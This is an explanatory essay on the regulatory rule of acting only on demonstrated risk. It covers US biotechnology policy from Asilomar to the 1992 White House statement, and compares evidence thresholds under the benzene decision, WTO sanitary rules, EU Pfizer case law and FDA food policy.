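# Regulating only demonstrated risks: how the rule works, where it fails, and what it means for frontier AI

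## The rule and its origin in American biotechnology policy

Under one common rule of regulation, an agency may restrict a product only when scientific evidence shows that the product poses a risk. For example, a company may sell a tomato carrying a gene from a bacterium until someone produces evidence of risk, such as a feeding study in which animals fell ill or a laboratory test in which the new protein behaved like a known allergen. The agency cannot block the sale merely because nobody has eaten such a tomato before, or because a critic can describe how the new gene might set off an allergy.

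American administrations developed this approach between 1984 and 1992 for genetically modified crops and microbes. Its best-known wording comes from the New York attorney Emily Marden, who wrote in *Risk and Regulation* (2003) that "only regulation grounded in verifiable scientific risks would be tolerated". The argument over the rule has since moved to other technologies, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

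### Basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone comes into contact with it. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its size, so a poison locked in a vault is a serious hazard but a very small risk. A risk is verifiable when it rests on evidence that other people can check, such as a feeding study that a second laboratory can repeat. It is not enough to argue that a modified tomato might contain a toxin because inserted genes sometimes disrupt neighbouring genes, even if the argument is sensible.

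Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. It makes any rule based on risk hard to apply, because there is no agreed probability to combine with the size of the harm.

Four legal terms describe how the law treats the tomato while the evidence is thin. The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if it does not. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be, for example "more likely than not". The evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence a regulator needs before imposing a control, and the default is what the law allows or forbids in the meantime. In the tomato case, the agency carries the burden and the default is that the tomato may be sold. If the company carried the burden instead, the same lack of evidence would keep the tomato off the market.

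The precautionary principle is the usual rival to the rule. Its weak form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Strong forms require the maker to prove safety first. Marden describes the principle in general terms as saying that people should avoid, or at least limit, a technology whose safety is uncertain, which leans towards the strong end. The weak form is easier to reconcile with a rule of demonstrated risk than the politics suggest. An agency can follow both if it needs only modest evidence to act, but not if it must wait for proof of harm.

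### From Asilomar to the courts

American oversight of genetic engineering began with controls adopted before anyone had demonstrated harm. In 1973, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms warned the president of the National Academy of Sciences in a letter that the technique might be hazardous. The next year, an Academy committee called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, and in February 1975 researchers met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to decide what should follow. Some wanted no rules at all, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, an account from the mid-1980s. Those who prevailed thought that the possible dangers demanded restrictions, or at least that scientists would do better to write their own than to wait for outsiders to do it.

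The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. NIH sorted experiments by risk and set a level of containment for each category. Containment relied on both special laboratories and weakened host organisms. NIH prohibited some experiments, including releases into the environment.

As evidence came in, NIH loosened the controls from 1978 onwards. By the mid-1980s, nearly 90 percent of experiments with DNA joined in this way (recombinant DNA) fell outside the guidelines. Alexander Rich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that between 100,000 and a million such experiments had been done worldwide without "a sniffle". He reported that many scientists now saw Asilomar as an overreaction to imaginary risks, though outsiders still admired it as statesmanship.

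Later policy relied heavily on that record, which was narrower than it sounded. It came from laboratories, many of them working under containment, and mostly from one weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. William Gartland of NIH's recombinant DNA office expected outdoor releases to be a much more complex problem, with dozens of organisms in dozens of settings.

The question of outdoor releases reached the courts through a frost experiment. In September 1982, researchers at the University of California at Berkeley asked NIH for permission to field-test bacteria from which they had deleted the DNA that helps ice form on plants. NIH approved the test. In September 1983, the Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, sued, arguing that NIH had not studied the environmental effects as federal law required. Judge John Sirica blocked the test and barred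 NIH from approving any more releases. In February 1985, an appeals court ruled that NIH did not have to write a full environmental impact statement, but it kept the Berkeley test on hold until NIH had prepared a shorter assessment.

Meanwhile, Congress had begun to consider whether the country needed a new law. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* recounts that Congressmen Douglas Walgren and Albert Gore held a hearing in June 1983. The resulting report said that a highly damaging outcome was unlikely, but expressed doubt that agencies could regulate risks that nobody could quantify. At a Senate hearing in September 1984, officials from NIH, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture testified that existing statutes needed some clarification but no action from Congress. The House held another hearing in 1985, but Congress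 passed no law specific to the technology.

### The Coordinated Framework and Marden's three tenets

The Reagan White House set up an interagency working group in the spring of 1984. Marden describes it as a response to interest in Congress, and possibly also to Rifkin's lawsuit. The group published a proposal on 31 December 1984 and the final version, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), in June 1986. The framework mainly divided the work among agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture oversaw plants and animals, and EPA oversaw microbial pesticides and most other microbes intended for release into the environment.

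Looking back in 2003, Marden condensed the policy of the Reagan and first Bush administrations into three tenets:

1. Regulators look at the product of genetic modification and not at the process that made it.
2. They regulate only on the basis of verifiable scientific risks.
3. Modified products lie on a continuum with existing ones, so existing statutes are sufficient.

These tenets are in her words, and some match the 1986 text more closely than others. The third closely matches the preamble, where officials wrote that existing statutes "seem adequate". The first matches only partly. FDA rejected "a priori assumptions about certain processes", but it also announced that most products made with the new techniques would need new marketing applications, because the techniques might introduce new contaminants or structural changes.

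Neither the preamble nor FDA's introduction to its own policy contains an equivalent sentence for the second tenet, and their text suggests the opposite. Each review required a product's safety to be "satisfactorily demonstrated to the regulatory agency prior to commercialization". FDA noted that the laws it administered put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The framework also marked out two classes of organism for review, those that cause disease and those that combine genetic material from different genera, without first requiring evidence that a particular organism was harmful.

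The demand for evidence of risk came later, under George H. W. Bush, as an answer to the question of when an agency should use its authority if it had a choice. The 1986 framework had settled which agency had authority over which product but had mostly left this question open. A committee of the agencies tried and failed to agree on an answer, and the work passed to the President's Council on Competitiveness, a group led by Vice President Dan Quayle to promote American industry.

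The new language became firmer over about two years. In July 1990 the White House proposed exempting planned releases from oversight "unless information concerning the risk posed by the introduction indicates that oversight is necessary". In February 1991 the Council published its *Report on National Biotechnology Policy*, which by Marden's account told the government to presume minimal risk unless there was evidence to the contrary. A Council fact sheet of April 1991 came closest to her second tenet by stating that health and safety regulations in general should address risks that are "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote".

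The Federal Register (1992) published the final policy statement on 27 February. Where the law gave agencies discretion, they were to exercise oversight "only upon evidence that the risk posed by the introduction is unreasonable", a test that weighs the benefit of a control against its cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Loosens Controls on Biotech Industry* reported that agencies would in effect have to prove that a product posed a risk before asserting their authority over it.

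Marden's second tenet is a fair summary of the policy as it stood in 1992, but it does not fit the 1986 text well. Even for 1992 it needs two qualifications. The 1992 statement did not override statutory duties, so products that already required review by law still had to be reviewed. Officials also accepted that an agency might need to collect more information if it had reason to suspect a risk but knew too little to judge it. That is milder than the policy Marden describes, which directed agencies not to hypothesize about dangers or search for them. Her complaint that nobody had defined what evidence would count is better supported, since the officials acknowledged that their principles did not dictate how to evaluate information on risk.

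### Why officials wanted the rule

Officials began their case for the rule in the Federal Register by arguing that agencies cannot address every possible problem and that money spent on small risks is unavailable for large ones. They took this argument from EPA's Science Advisory Board, which had warned in September 1990 that a society that spends finite resources on lower-priority problems will face needlessly high risks elsewhere.

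A second reason was that new regulations are often unfair to new products, burdening them most while exempting older ones that may be more dangerous. A farmer who faces a long review for an engineered microbe, and none for an established chemical, has a reason to stay with the chemical. On this view, a control imposed out of caution can leave people less safe without the agency noticing.

Officials turned to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, for scientific support. Its 1989 report *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* concluded that genetic modification does not in itself make an organism riskier. The same physical and biological laws govern organisms modified by old and new methods, and crops modified by molecular techniques should pose the same risks as conventionally bred crops with similar traits. The newer methods are also more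 precise, so their users know more about what they have changed.

The Council held that information about how an organism was made is important for understanding it, but that the method is not a useful criterion for deciding how much oversight the organism needs. When Marden quotes this passage, he replaces the first point with an ellipsis, which makes the scientists sound more dismissive of process than they were.

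The finding supports the first tenet well, but the second much less. If the method of modification is a poor guide to danger, then a modified tomato and a conventionally bred one with the same trait deserve the same treatment. It does not follow that either should be sold without examination until someone shows a risk. A country could accept all of the 1989 report and still require tests of every new variety, however it was made.

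Scientists also disagreed. A short Academy paper of 1987 had already found no "unique hazards" in the new techniques, and *Modified Rules for Modified Bugs* (Marchant, 1988) records ecologists' objections to it. Daniel Simberloff of Florida State University called its emphasis on similarity to older methods disingenuous, since recombinant DNA made possible changes that traditional breeding could never have produced. David Pimentel of Cornell complained that the panel of five included only one ecologist. In June 1988 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, judged ecological disruption improbable but potentially extremely severe, and found the science too incomplete to justify some of the existing exemptions from review. Such risks are hard to handle with a rule that waits for evidence.

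The last official reason was industrial competitiveness. When the White House (1986) announced the framework, it credited American leadership in biotechnology partly to "an appropriate regulatory climate" and expected the policy to make American firms more competitive abroad. This view had support in both parties. Gore, by then a Democratic senator, wanted government to guide biotechnology without controlling it, and Richard Mahoney of Monsanto warned that American farmers might one day buy engineered seed from Japan or Europe. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of EPA, also valued American leadership. He told the same National Academies symposium that too much regulation could lose the lead, but that sloppy or closed regulation could too, because companies depend on public trust in the agency that clears their products.

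### What the critics saw

Critics thought the industrial reason came first and the others followed. According to Marden, the White House worked hard to preserve American dominance, headed off legislation, and shaped the three tenets to secure the industry's growth. Documents support this view. The body that drafted the 1992 statement existed to promote industry, and President Bush presented the new policy as a way to turn a $4 billion business into a $50 billion one by the end of the decade. When FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, sent his agency's 1992 food policy to his superiors, he noted that it was in line with White House interest in the industry's "safe, speedy development". D. Douglas Hopkins of the Environmental Defense Fund objected that agencies now carried a heavy burden in the one field where a mistake could multiply. He said that if a few organisms are released, "you can end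 up with many millions".

The charge fits 1991 and 1992 better than 1986. Two years after the framework appeared, Marchant found that all sides were dissatisfied and many companies called the rules too strict. He thought biotechnology was perhaps the first technology to be regulated before it had caused any harm. The frost-resisting bacteria were applied to about 2,500 strawberry plants in California in April 1987, after delays that put the project's commercial future in doubt. Not everyone in the industry asked for looser rules. Roger Salquist, who ran the California firm Calgene, told the Los Angeles Times in 1992 that loosening the regulations for its own sake was "a nonsense issue" because the system was working.

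Peck (2013), in *Does Regulation Chill Democratic Deliberation*, criticizes the third tenet on different grounds. She argues that the executive branch, by fitting a new technology under old statutes, settled the matter before the public had formed a view, and that Congress then lost interest. Her example is a herbicide-resistant Kentucky bluegrass from the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro. The Department of Agriculture regulated modified plants under a law on plant pests, which applied because developers had generally used bacteria or viruses to insert new genes. Scotts instead used a "gene gun" that shoots DNA-coated metal particles into cells, and in July 2011 the department confirmed that it had no power over the grass. The bluegrass avoided regulation because of the process used to make it, though the policy was supposed to ignore process and nobody had shown the grass to be safer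 than earlier crops.

### The European starting point

European regulators focused on how a product was made. As Marden describes their position, genetic modification was new and might have unintended hazardous consequences, which was reason enough to review its products and hold them back while doubts remained. They disagreed with Washington partly about whether a method's novelty is evidence of risk. American officials thought it was almost irrelevant, since the traits of the finished tomato determine its risk and can be tested. The Europeans worried about effects that nobody had thought to test for, which one would expect from a new method. The European Commission had approved only a limited number of modified varieties, and a moratorium on new approvals was in its fourth year when the United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization in May 2003.

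## How much evidence the rule demands: four legal tests

A duty to have evidence of risk leaves open how much evidence an agency needs. One court might accept a single animal study, while another might require evidence of illness in people. American officials, the US Supreme Court, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the courts of the European Union have each set an evidence threshold. The four differ in how they treat costs, and even more in how they treat a danger that scientists can describe but have not measured.

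### Unreasonable risk: the White House test

The 1992 White House statement reserved discretionary oversight for releases that posed an unreasonable risk. In the Federal Register, officials defined a risk as unreasonable when the full value of reducing it exceeds the full cost of the control. An agency following that definition would estimate the risk and how much each possible control would reduce it, then compare the value of that reduction with the control's cost.

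The test therefore has no fixed cut-off. The same risk can be unreasonable if a cheap control exists and reasonable if the only control is expensive. Officials told agencies to choose the control with the largest net benefit, from options that included published advice, notice to a local committee, advance approval and a ban. Agencies also had to consider how far state law and customers' preference for safe products already protected people. Where that protection was adequate, an agency might add no controls.

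The evidence had to cover the organism, how people would use it and the environment it would enter. For the organism, officials listed traits such as its ability to cause disease, the range of hosts it could infect and how easily antibiotics or other means could control it. For the environment, they listed wild relatives that might pick up a new gene and insects that might carry it. They took most of these factors from ecologists' work.

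Officials suggested comparison as one way to weigh these factors. If a comparable organism had already been released safely into a comparable environment, the new one should face no more oversight than the old one did. For example, the maker of a modified soil bacterium could point to an unmodified strain that farmers had used for decades. This approach requires no new tests, but it only works if someone looked for harm in the earlier cases.

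It is also somewhat circular. After commenters on the 1990 draft complained about the word "similar", officials asked instead whether two introductions posed comparable risks. An agency can hardly answer that without already knowing the risk of the new introduction.

Suspicion alone allowed an agency to collect information about a risk it could not yet judge, as long as it asked only for the most useful facts and got them at the lowest possible cost. Officials did not say whether the release had to wait for the answers.

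A cost-benefit comparison can be made without demonstrated harm. An economist could use a guessed probability, or ask how probable the harm would have to be for the control's benefits to exceed its costs. The 1992 test seems to rule this out by allowing oversight "only upon evidence". But officials left agencies to decide how to evaluate information on risk, so it was never clear whether a sound theoretical argument could count as evidence.

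### Significant risk: the benzene decision

The Supreme Court had faced a similar problem twelve years earlier over benzene, a common industrial chemical. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Researchers had shown that heavy exposure causes leukemia, but they knew much less about exposures of 10 ppm and below.

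OSHA had two main studies to go on. One, at two Ohio plants, found at least five times the expected number of leukemia cases, but the researchers wrongly suggested that exposures had generally been no higher than 15 ppm. In the other, Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 ppm. But all three had probably worked with other possible carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures.

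OSHA did not think it needed better evidence, because its policy for any carcinogen was to assume that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve and afford. It refused to rely on an industry witness's calculation that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) rejected this approach. The statute required OSHA to make workplaces safe, and he reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. People drive cars and breathe city air without thinking either is unsafe. Before imposing a new limit, OSHA therefore had to show that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing one and that a change could reduce that risk. The standard of proof was "at least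 more likely than not".

Stevens gave only rough guidance on what counts as a significant risk. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapour is. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to draw a line between them. He accepted in a footnote that its choice would rest largely on policy.

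OSHA might have won by using the industry's own figures. Two deaths every six years add up to 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 if the same 30,000 workers stay throughout. That is close to the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. He faulted OSHA for declining to make such a finding, though he did not say whether it would have been enough.

The opinion also gave agencies more latitude than its reputation suggests:

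- An agency does not need anything close to scientific certainty.
- It can make cautious assumptions, and err towards too much protection, if reputable scientists support them.
- Animal studies can help to show that a risk is significant. In the vinyl chloride studies that Stevens cited, 100 of 200 exposed animals died within 11 months.
- An agency can order air monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, and tighten the limit later if its assumptions prove wrong.

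Later courts and agencies treated significant risk as the test, although Stevens wrote only for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. Justice Lewis Powell joined most of the opinion, but not the part containing the "more likely than not" standard and the illustrative odds, so only three of the nine justices endorsed those passages. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote, but on the ground that Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to the Secretary of Labor.

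The plurality did not decide whether OSHA also had to weigh benefits against costs. In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that OSHA did not have to. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk from a toxic substance, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible. The benzene test is therefore harder to pass than the White House test because the agency must show a significant risk, but easier because the agency can then impose controls that would fail a cost-benefit test.

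Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the decision put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. He argued that when nobody can measure a risk, the agency will be powerless to act and workers will go on facing it. Stevens had acknowledged the stakes at oral argument, telling counsel, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," a remark that opens the law review note *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*. In his written opinion, he replied to Marshall that OSHA had not shown that an estimate was impossible, because it had not seriously tried to make one.

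Stevens was right about benzene, since OSHA later estimated the risk numerically and, in 1987, adopted the same limit of 1 ppm. But his reply does not help with a substance for which no figures exist.

The dust in cottonseed oil mills came close to being such a case. A brief from the U.S. Department of Justice reports that all the medical experts agreed the dust had some biological activity, similar in kind to that of cotton textile mill dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. But the Secretary of Labor, applying the benzene test, found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could reduce. The government exempted the mills from the dust limit but kept medical checks for their workers, which the experts had recommended partly to collect the missing evidence. Under the benzene test, a plausible mechanism can justify monitoring people for illness but probably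 not reducing their exposure.

### The WTO agreement and how countries use it

American companies brought the benzene case against their own government. Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, in force since 1995, one country can bring a similar challenge against another. The agreement covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as toxins in food, pests and diseases. Three of its provisions set the evidence threshold:

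- **Article 2.2** requires countries to base these rules on scientific principles, and not to keep them in place "without sufficient scientific evidence".
- **Article 5.1** requires countries to base them on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances".
- **Article 5.7** allows a provisional measure, meaning a temporary control on incomplete evidence, when there is not enough science to assess the risk. The country must look for the missing evidence and review the control within a reasonable time.

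Much of trade law targets discrimination, such as a rule that burdens foreign beef but not domestic beef. In *Japan*, a commentary on a dispute over apples, Neven and Weiler emphasize that this agreement also constrains health measures that are neither discriminatory nor protectionist. For example, the European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones also applied to European farmers, but the United States and Canada could still challenge it by arguing that it lacked a scientific basis.

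A complaint begins with talks between the governments. If these fail, a panel hears both sides and may consult scientists, and either side can appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body. A country that loses must change its rule or risk trade sanctions. In 1999, after Europe kept its hormone ban despite losing, the WTO authorized the United States to impose sanctions worth about $117 million a year. The threat is weaker now because the Appellate Body has lacked a quorum since December 2019, so a losing country can stall a case by filing an appeal that the tribunal cannot hear.

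The *Hormones* ruling of 1998 settled how much evidence Article 5.1 requires. The panel that first heard the case had asked whether harm was probable. The WTO's Appellate Body pointed out that the agreement refers to the "potential" for harm, which means only that harm is possible. It found that the agreement sets no minimum size of risk and does not require the risk to be expressed as a number. The risk did not have to be one that scientists could reproduce in a laboratory, and a country could consider how people actually behave, including how they use a product.

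The Appellate Body ruled that a country cannot base a ban on "theoretical uncertainty", the uncertainty that remains because science can never prove that a substance will not someday cause harm. This uncertainty exists for everything people eat, so it would justify banning any food.

Europe's lawyers had argued that the precautionary principle allowed for scientific disagreement. The Appellate Body held that the principle could not override Article 5.1, but that a responsible government may sometimes act on a minority view from qualified and respected researchers, particularly when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent. The risk assessment must "reasonably support" the control, but the country can use one done by another government or an international body.

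Europe still lost, because its evidence was too general. Its studies covered the cancer risk from hormones as a class, but not from residues in meat from treated cattle. The most specific evidence came from George Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, who put the risk from the added oestrogens at between zero and one in a million. The Appellate Body objected that his opinion was not based on research into hormone residues in meat, and that one such opinion could not support the ban. It did not call the risk too small.

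The European Commission (1998) welcomed the ruling on the day it was issued, noting that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions. The Commission could reasonably claim that the law had moved in Europe's favour, although the ban had failed. Peck reads the WTO cases more strictly, as rejecting restrictions that lacked a risk assessment "establishing a causal link" between the product and the health concern. That overstates the *Hormones* test, which requires the assessment to support the control but not to prove that the product causes harm.

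### Provisional measures under Article 5.7

Europe had chosen not to rely on Article 5.7 in 1998, so the main rulings on provisional measures came later. In the WTO's *Japan* (1999), a dispute over quarantine tests for different varieties of fruit, the Appellate Body identified four conditions for such measures. There must be too little scientific evidence, and the country must base the measure on the information it has. It must then try to obtain better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A country that fails any of these conditions loses the article's protection. Japan lost because it had not looked for the missing evidence or reviewed its measure in time.

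Prevost (2005) notes that *Japan Apples* (2003) was the first case on what counts as too little evidence. Japan admitted American apples only from orchards free of fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. It also required a buffer zone around each orchard, repeated inspections and a chlorine wash. The United States argued that mature, healthy apples do not spread the disease.

Japan argued that Article 5.7 protected its rules on imported apples because doubts remained about the risk. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a country can use Article 5.7 only when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment, not simply because scientists are still unsure. Scientists had studied fire blight for about 200 years, so there was plenty of evidence, and almost all of it suggested that healthy apples were a negligible risk.

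As a result, Article 5.7 gives countries the most freedom over the dangers that scientists have studied least. A country may be able to provisionally ban a new, untested chemical but not one with decades of mostly reassuring studies and one troubling finding, even if a cautious person would worry about both. This is defensible as a way to encourage research, but it can leave a government with no legal basis for controlling a danger that scientists have studied thoroughly and still do not understand.

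In the *Biotech* dispute, a panel applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the European moratorium on new approvals, along with six member states' bans on crops the EU had already approved. In 2006 the panel ruled that the moratorium had caused unjustified delay, which is a procedural fault. It rejected the national bans because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and found no reason for a ban, so the six governments could not claim that there was too little evidence to assess the risk. The panel expressly did not decide whether genetically modified foods are safe.

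Two years later, *Continued Suspension* (2008) made the test easier for cautious governments to meet. Europe had replaced its hormone ban in 2003 with a permanent ban on one hormone and provisional bans on five others, but the United States and Canada had kept their sanctions. An international expert committee had found the hormones safe in meat when farmers used them properly, and the panel thought Europe needed substantial new evidence to reopen the question. The Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that it is enough for new research to cast doubt on whether the older evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk, even if the research does not overturn what scientists believed before.

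The Appellate Body also told panels to check that a country's assessment draws on respectable science, that its reasoning is coherent and that its conclusions support the control, rather than decide for themselves which scientists are right. It threw out the panel's findings partly because two of the panel's experts had worked on the international evaluations that Europe was disputing. Neither side won outright. The United States settled with the EU in 2009 and Canada did so in 2011, each in return for more access to the European market for hormone-free beef.

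It is still unclear how closely outsiders should examine a country's assessment. In 2010 the Appellate Body upheld a panel's ruling against Australia's restrictions on apples from New Zealand. The panel had closely examined estimates that Australian experts had made with little data. Schropp (2012) argues that some of these judgements involve subjective trade-offs that outsiders cannot properly review. His argument is strongest where evidence is scarce, because an expert estimating an unknown probability must decide which mistake would be worse. But if panels never questioned such estimates, they could not tell honest ones from excuses to block imports.

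### The European Union after Pfizer

EU courts review precautionary measures under a more permissive test. The best-known statement of it is in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided in September 2002 by the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. The Council, made up of national ministers, had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would develop resistance and pass it to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. In its favour, the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, whose government had raised the concern.

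The court upheld the ban. It held that the EU's institutions may act before a danger is fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. The scientific evidence available at the time must adequately back up the risk, even if it does not prove that the risk is real or show how large it is.

Decisions under this test have a scientific stage and a political one. Experts first assess the danger as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and their advice must be independent and open to scrutiny. Elected or appointed officials then decide how much risk the public should accept, although they cannot demand zero risk, because no product would meet that standard. Officials may depart from their experts' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges intervene only if the officials have made a manifest error, exceeded their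 powers or imposed a burden out of proportion to the aim.

*Pfizer* helps show how little evidence the rule can require. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in farm animals, and a Danish study in rats suggested that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut. But nobody had shown that virginiamycin in feed had made any person's infection harder to treat. The court accepted a mechanism with partial experimental support and did not require evidence of harm to people.

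Later rulings have mostly confirmed this approach. *Gowan* (2010) concerned the fungicide fenarimol. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that regulators may impose restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materializes. In *Bayer CropScience* (2021), it upheld limits on two insecticides that may harm bees and rejected the argument that regulators needed an exhaustive risk assessment before acting.

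Two other rulings show that precaution has limits in European law. In 2018 the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the European Commission had not examined what they would cost or what would happen without them. In *Fidenato* (2017), the Court of Justice considered an Italian ban on a genetically modified maize that the EU had approved. EU legislators had allowed emergency bans only where a serious risk was evident, and the court held that Italy could not use the general precautionary principle to lower that threshold.

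### One substance under the four tests

Suppose a company uses an engineered bacterium to make a preservative for stored grain, and 100,000 people come into contact with the preservative. To keep the comparison simple, assume all four tests apply to it.

Suppose first that good studies put each person's risk of dying from the preservative at 1 in 10,000. A control that eliminates the risk would cost $60 million, and analysts value each death avoided at $10 million.

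The expected number of deaths is 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10, so the control is worth $100 million and leaves a net benefit of $40 million. Under the White House test, the risk is therefore unreasonable and the agency can act. If the control removed only half the risk, it would be worth $50 million, less than it costs. And if protective masks costing $10 million would prevent six of the deaths, they would leave a net benefit of $50 million, more than the control does, so the agency should choose the masks and accept the other four deaths.

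Under the benzene test, the agency looks mainly at each person's risk. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is a tenth of the one Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on, and 100,000 times the one he dismissed. OSHA could probably call it significant if it explained why. It would not have to show that the deaths avoided were worth $60 million, only that the industry could carry out the control and survive the expense. If only 1,000 people were exposed and the control still cost $60 million, the control would clearly fail the White House test. OSHA might still act, because each worker's risk would be the same.

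A control on the preservative would face little difficulty at the WTO. A country could rely on the studies as its risk assessment, without showing that the risk exceeded any minimum size. An exporter's best argument would be that another control would protect people just as well while restricting trade less. In the EU, the evidence would be well above the *Pfizer* threshold. Officials would have to consider the $60 million, because a control must be proportionate, but they would not have to show a net benefit in dollars.

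In another version of this example, chemists can explain how the preservative might damage DNA, but nobody has tested it on animals or followed the health of people who handle it.

The White House calculation is impossible because there is no measured risk to multiply by 100,000. The agency could ask the company for information, but even that request might fail if a comparable preservative already had a good record. OSHA probably could not show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The cottonseed mills case suggests that OSHA might still be able to require medical checks, though the experts in that case at least agreed that the dust was biologically active.

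A WTO member would have a better chance. With no studies, there is too little evidence for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7 could permit a provisional ban. The country would need to show that the proposed mechanism pointed to a possible risk from this preservative, not just the theoretical uncertainty that remains about any food. It would also have to seek more evidence. If it kept the ban for years without commissioning any research, it would lose, as Japan did in 1999.

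The outcome in the EU is the hardest to predict. If the mechanism is only theoretical, a court could well call the risk purely hypothetical. If laboratory tests on related chemicals had shown the same reaction, the case would look more like *Pfizer*, and a ban would have a fair chance of surviving. The result would depend on whether judges counted those tests as evidence about the preservative itself.

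| Test | Measured risk of 1 in 10,000 | Plausible mechanism, no data |
|---|---|---|
| White House statement (1992) | Control allowed: worth $100 million and costs $60 million | No control, but the agency may ask for information |
| Benzene decision (1980) | Control probably allowed if the agency explains why the risk is significant | Probably no exposure limit, but perhaps medical checks |
| WTO agreement (1995) | Control allowed, with no minimum size of risk | Provisional control probably allowed if the country seeks evidence and reviews the control |
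| EU case law since *Pfizer* (2002) | Control allowed if it is proportionate | Uncertain: depends on whether experiments support the mechanism |

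## Who must prove what when evidence is missing

Nobody had tested the grain preservative in the second version of that example, so its legal status would depend heavily on who was supposed to test it. Under the rule of demonstrated risk, the agency carries the burden of proof, and the company may keep selling by default until someone produces a study that demonstrates a risk. This is true whether the evidence is missing because the science is difficult or because nobody has looked.

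Under American drug law, by contrast, a company has had to show FDA since 1938 that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 that it also works. Insufficient information about safety is itself a ground for refusal, so FDA does not need to suspect a particular harm. A rule of demonstrated risk would leave grain containing an untested molecule on sale, but FDA would refuse a pill containing the same molecule because the studies were missing.

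Refusing products by default until their developers prove them safe is expensive. Reason's *A "Moderate" Prohibition*, an opinion article against stricter rules for modified crops, cites an estimate that bringing one new drug to market costs $800 million. Few new tomato varieties could earn that back.

### The presumption of safety for modified foods

American food law contained both defaults, and in 1992 FDA had to decide which one applied to genetic modification. Pelletier's *Food Safety and Consumer Choice Policy* describes the two relevant clauses. Under the food additive clause, a producer must petition FDA before selling a food with a new additive, and usually needs extensive tests to show a "reasonable certainty of no harm". Substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, such as vinegar and spices, are exempt. Whole foods fall under the adulteration clause. Their producers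 need no approval, but FDA can act against a food containing something that may injure health.

A modified tomato is a whole food with something deliberately added, so either clause could apply. In its policy statement of 29 May 1992, FDA treated the inserted DNA and the substances it was meant to produce as the possible additives. FDA presumed the inserted DNA to be safe because people eat DNA in every meal. It reserved the petition process for new proteins, fats or other substances that differed significantly from those already in food. Anything harmful that appeared unexpectedly fell under the adulteration clause, so in practice FDA would deal with it after the food was on sale. FDA advised companies to consult it before marketing but did not require them to.

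The presumption mattered most for unexpected effects, which FDA understood least. According to Pelletier (2005), a nutrition scientist at Cornell, FDA accepted that an inserted gene could disrupt other genes or alter several traits at once. Nobody knew whether this happened more often than in ordinary breeding, and FDA could not identify methods for producers to screen for unintended toxins and allergens. Evidence against the presumption was therefore unlikely to emerge before a food went on sale.

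Some of FDA's own staff objected while the policy was in draft. Their memos became public through a lawsuit, and *Science, Law, and Politics in FDA's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy* (Pelletier, 2005) reprints extracts. Linda Kahl, a compliance officer, complained in January 1992 that the draft was forcing a conclusion that the old and new methods did not differ. She wrote that the agency's technical experts thought the methods led to different risks, and that there were no data on which risks were larger. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, doubted that plant breeders under pressure to release a product would always catch the changes caused by powerful genetic switches inserted at random into a plant's DNA.

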